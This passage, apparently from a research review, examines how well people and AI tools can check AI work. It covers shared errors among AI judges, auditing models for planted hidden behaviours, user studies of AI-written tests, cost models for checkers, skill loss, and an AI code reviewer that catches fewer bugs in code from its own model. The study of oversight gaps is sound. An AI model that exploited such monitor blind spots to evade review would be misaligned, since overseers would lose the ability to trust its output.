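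Using models from different companies should reduce shared errors, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes using judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But these companies train on much of the same public text, so their models may still make the same mistakes. Checkers can also share errors because some cases are hard for everyone. In *SciIntBench*, the AI judges agreed with people least often on requests with a hidden purpose, and the people also agreed least with one another on those requests.

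Comparing checkers is still useful when they disagree, because a person then knows where to look. Slater and colleagues used judges from three developers and found only moderate agreement, at 0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Agreement is harder to interpret, since the judges may all be wrong. An auditor can estimate how often two checkers miss the same examples of one kind of fault by planting 100 of them. If each checker misses ten, and eight of those are missed by both, the pair misses 8%, far more than the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

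### Carlsmith's case for research with measurable results

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more hopeful. In a 2025 essay, he argues that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. The easiest tasks to evaluate are those where success means a number going up. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of judging it. Conceptual work is the hardest, because people can often check it only by thinking about it.

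Carlsmith says a lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science. He would automate that part first, along with work that people can check by formal methods such as proofs. AI systems could then run many experiments on oversight, such as testing ways to detect deception, and the results would help people judge conceptual research. He accepts that this could fail. People often have good reason to think that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and it may be harder to get such evidence about an AI.

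Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that experiments which look easy to check contain many hidden judgements. Automated testing of a model involves choosing which behaviours to look for, building the situations and interpreting what happens. In Bloom, an AI makes nearly all of these judgements. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that alignment research can rely on later failures to correct its mistakes, as science usually does, because here the failure could be the release of a dangerous model.

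AuditBench gives each side some support. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could discover that Petri's results made their investigator slightly worse. Few people would have guessed this from reading about the tools, and it is the kind of correction Carlsmith is counting on. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training, so nobody knows how well a 58% success rate would carry over to hidden behaviours that weren't planted.

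Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could narrow the disagreement. One would give non-experts tasks that experts can judge reliably and measure how much different oversight methods help. Another would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers while people, with AI assistance, try to find them.

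## Whether tools leave people better able to audit

People who use a checking tool could have the same trouble as AuditBench's AI investigator, since a tool can be accurate without making its user a better judge. No experiment seems to have compared how accurately people judge when given an AI's verdict with how accurately others judge when given an AI-written checking tool. Researchers have tested parts of the question, mostly with programmers and short pieces of code.

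### Choosing between programs with the help of tests

TiCoder uses an AI to write several versions of a program and some tests. It shows the user a test, asks whether a correct program should pass it, and removes the versions inconsistent with the answer. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested it with 15 programmers, nine of them from universities (*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, 2024). In each of three tasks, the programmers had to find the one correct version of a short function among five that GPT-3.5 had supposedly just written. Each person used a different method for each task.

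| What the programmer saw | Right answers | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the code | 40% | 5 min 28 s | 45 |
| Two tests to accept or reject, then the code | 84% | 4 min 44 s | 28 |
| Two test inputs to complete with the right output, then the code | 64% | 4 min 14 s | 30 |

Accuracy doubled when people accepted or rejected tests, a large and statistically significant effect. The 64% was not significantly better than 40%, and the differences in time could be due to chance.

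Some of the gain may have come from having fewer wrong versions to choose from rather than from better judgment. Correct answers about the tests ruled out one or two of the five versions, which would raise the success rate of a random guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%. The comparison group also saw only the code, not a verdict such as "the third version is right".

One of the tests asked for the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. The answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that answer accepted it. When people had to supply the answer themselves, half of them wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have noticed if the AI's test had also given 3 as the answer.

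### Recognising a wrong test

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied that risk with 86 Python programmers. An *assertion* is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false, so it can serve as an oracle. The programmers judged assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for 26 short functions. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both correct and wrong assertions.

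One function returns the values that two lists have in common, listing each value once. This is the wrong assertion for it, with the names changed for clarity:

```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

Only 10% of the programmers who saw the assertion realised that it was wrong. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1] and so raises a false alarm. The assertion is a single line, so keeping a tool short doesn't guarantee that people can judge it. Running the assertion on those two lists would expose the mistake at once.

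Explanations written by an AI did not improve accuracy. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people judged less accurately than with an exact explanation, but felt more confident than with no explanation. Experience made no detectable difference. People did better when they could match each part of an assertion to part of the function's description, so an AI could make its tools easier to audit by writing them so that people can do this.

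These results give some reason to doubt Barstad's preference for general programs, because people may find a general rule harder to judge than a single example. All the TiCoder participants rejected a wrong test about the text "Hello_world" when asked whether it should pass. But the two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose.

### What people do after the checks pass

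In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the supplied checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants repaired only 28 of the 71 faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

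People relied on the supplied checks alone in only 6 of the 71 cases. One participant explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". More often, people did extra checking that could not have exposed the fault. In 23 cases, this was something like re-running the given example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, people produced evidence that did expose the fault, but they misread it in 5 of those.

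In one task, the program added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero, but entering a cancelled charge would not have. A person with a good testing tool still has to think of trying a refund, unless the tool's author already has.

After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of faults they repaired then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the increase. The study had no group that worked without checks, so it can't show whether passing checks made people less careful.

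Outside the laboratory, many people check less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified about 500 researchers' accounts of how they check AI-written code. In 53% of the accounts, researchers said they ran the code to see whether it worked without errors. They mentioned reading the code in only 19%, and a test suite in 3%.

### The missing comparison with verdicts

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing verdicts. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They worked alone, with a review by GPT-4, or with a list the researchers presented as AI-written, which named every planted problem.

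Developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 reported, and mostly looked at the parts of the code it had mentioned. With GPT-4's help, they found more minor problems than developers working alone, but didn't find a greater number of serious ones. Even a complete list of the problems saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

Comparing this result with TiCoder's doesn't show that tests help more than verdicts, because the two experiments differed in their participants, tasks and measures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) compares AI-written harnesses with an AI's direct decisions, using 200 warnings about Android drivers, but it measures how well each method filters out false alarms, not how well people judge the results.

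There is even less evidence about proofs. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students rated AI-written specifications for clarity and accuracy. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, seven master's students completed more verification tasks with an AI tool than without it. Neither study tested whether people could recognise a wrong specification. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists as future work finding out which evidence helps people review AI-written code.

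A fair test would give two groups the same software, the same AI and the same time. One group would get the AI's verdicts and the other a checking tool built by the AI. The researchers would count how many planted faults each group caught and how many false alarms it believed.

### When a tool saves time

Suppose a person needs *v* minutes to check one verdict, so checking *n* verdicts takes *n*·*v* minutes. A tool takes *T* minutes to audit, and each of its *k* alarms takes *a* minutes to investigate. The tool saves time when

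*T* + *k*·*a* < *n*·*v*

For example, suppose auditing the tool takes 10 hours, investigating an alarm takes 30 minutes, and checking a verdict takes 15 minutes. If the tool raises one alarm for every four questions, it saves time only after 80 questions, when both methods have taken 20 hours. If it raises one alarm for every two questions, investigating alarms takes 15 minutes per question, as long as checking verdicts, so the tool never makes up the time spent auditing it.

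False alarms therefore matter a great deal. If each alarm takes *a* minutes to investigate and a share *f* of alarms are false, finding one real bug takes an average of *a*/(1 − *f*) minutes. The next table applies this formula, assuming 30 minutes per alarm, to the alarms that Lyu and colleagues checked by hand.

| System | Alarms | Real bugs | False alarms | Total time | Time per real bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
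| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.38% | 44.5 hours | 8.9 hours |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.31% | 64 hours | 38 minutes |

FuzzAgent takes more time in total, but finds about 20 times as many bugs.

The time *T* also varies between systems. FuzzAgent kept about 16 harnesses per library in each run, while PromptFuzz kept about 87. If an auditor spent 20 minutes on each harness, auditing one library's harnesses from a single run would take about 5 hours for FuzzAgent and 29 for PromptFuzz. Setting up PromptFuzz for a new library took people another 8 hours on average, whereas FuzzAgent did its own setup.

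This model leaves out the time lost to missed faults. A tool that never raises an alarm takes only *T*, so the broken libyaml harness would have appeared to save a lot of time. In the example with one alarm for every four questions, the tool saves 15 hours over 200 questions. If it misses one fault that checking the verdicts would have caught, and that fault takes two working days to fix, the tool no longer saves any time.

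The model also assumes that the tool answers the same questions as the verdicts and that people can check a verdict in a reasonable time, which the developer with the image parser can't do.

### Protection that nobody checks

Merely having a tool can give people false confidence. GitHub's researcher says that many developers treat fuzzing as a formality and feel "protected by Google" once their project joins OSS-Fuzz, even if its build is failing.

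Even when the build works, a harness can gradually stop testing much of the software. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) followed 342 C and C++ projects on OSS-Fuzz. Coverage usually stayed fairly stable, which is some evidence that people can reuse a tool for years. But about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and the share grew over longer periods. Common causes were new features, new input checks and changes to the build. In 2024, a security review of curl found that its developers had drastically cut their fuzzing coverage without noticing.

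Publishing coverage is a partial remedy, because outsiders can then see the gap. Görz and colleagues worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add warnings about falling coverage to Fuzz Introspector, a companion tool that reports how much of a project the fuzzers reach. But publishing coverage only helps if someone looks at it, and GStreamer's low coverage was public too.

Auditors may also stop reading a tool because it is too long. FuzzAgent, for example, is 17,000 lines of Python. An auditor can skip most of that and read the harnesses it produces, which are much shorter. This works only if the auditor also tests what the harnesses do, since people can misjudge even one line of code.

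### Skills that people stop practising

People who leave the checking to tools may lose the skills they need to judge the tools. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarises two studies. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), people who had AI help with unfamiliar coding tasks scored 17% lower on a later test of skill. Sankaranarayanan (2026) reported that people who had used AI without restrictions failed 77% of maintenance tasks when they later worked without it, compared with 39% for people whose AI use had been more structured.

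The best-known evidence from ordinary work comes from medicine, and it is disputed. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without AI. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients differed between the two periods.

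*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that people's later performance depended more on how much independent reasoning they kept doing than on how many times they asked for help. None of these studies involved checking tools, so the risk to auditors is plausible but unmeasured.

Planted faults could keep auditors in practice as well as test their tools. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a teaching platform that adds small, realistic bugs to AI-written code for students to find and repair. Auditors would probably need such exercises often. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people repaired 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from six people, so the real difference could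 be much smaller.

### OpenAI's experience with AI code review

A person can also keep judging the code with an AI's help instead of asking for a tool. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. A version of Codex reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code and comments on possible bugs. It can read the whole codebase and run the code, which helped it find more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is a good sign that the comments are useful, though programmers may also change code that was already correct.

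OpenAI decides which comments are worth showing with a formula much like the cost model above:

(chance the comment is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a missed bug would take five hours to deal with later, checking a comment takes 30 minutes, and a false alarm does no further harm. The comment is then worth showing if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. In practice, OpenAI deliberately lets the reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many. This makes each comment more trustworthy but makes a review with no comments weaker evidence that the code is sound.

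Checking a comment can be hard. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) recalls being sure that a Codex comment was wrong, then finding after an hour's work that it was right. Extra AI output can also slow reviewers down. In trials at Meta, engineers took longer to review code when they were shown AI-written patches, because they felt they had to check the patches too. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that hiding the patches from reviewers by default removed the delay.

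Trębacz says that people at OpenAI have begun to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe to release. That approval is a verdict, and it comes from the same underlying model that writes much of the code. But OpenAI can rerun the reviewer on known bugs, much as an auditor can test a fuzzer. In those tests, the reviewer caught many of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the compute used to write the code. It consistently caught a smaller share of the bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people.
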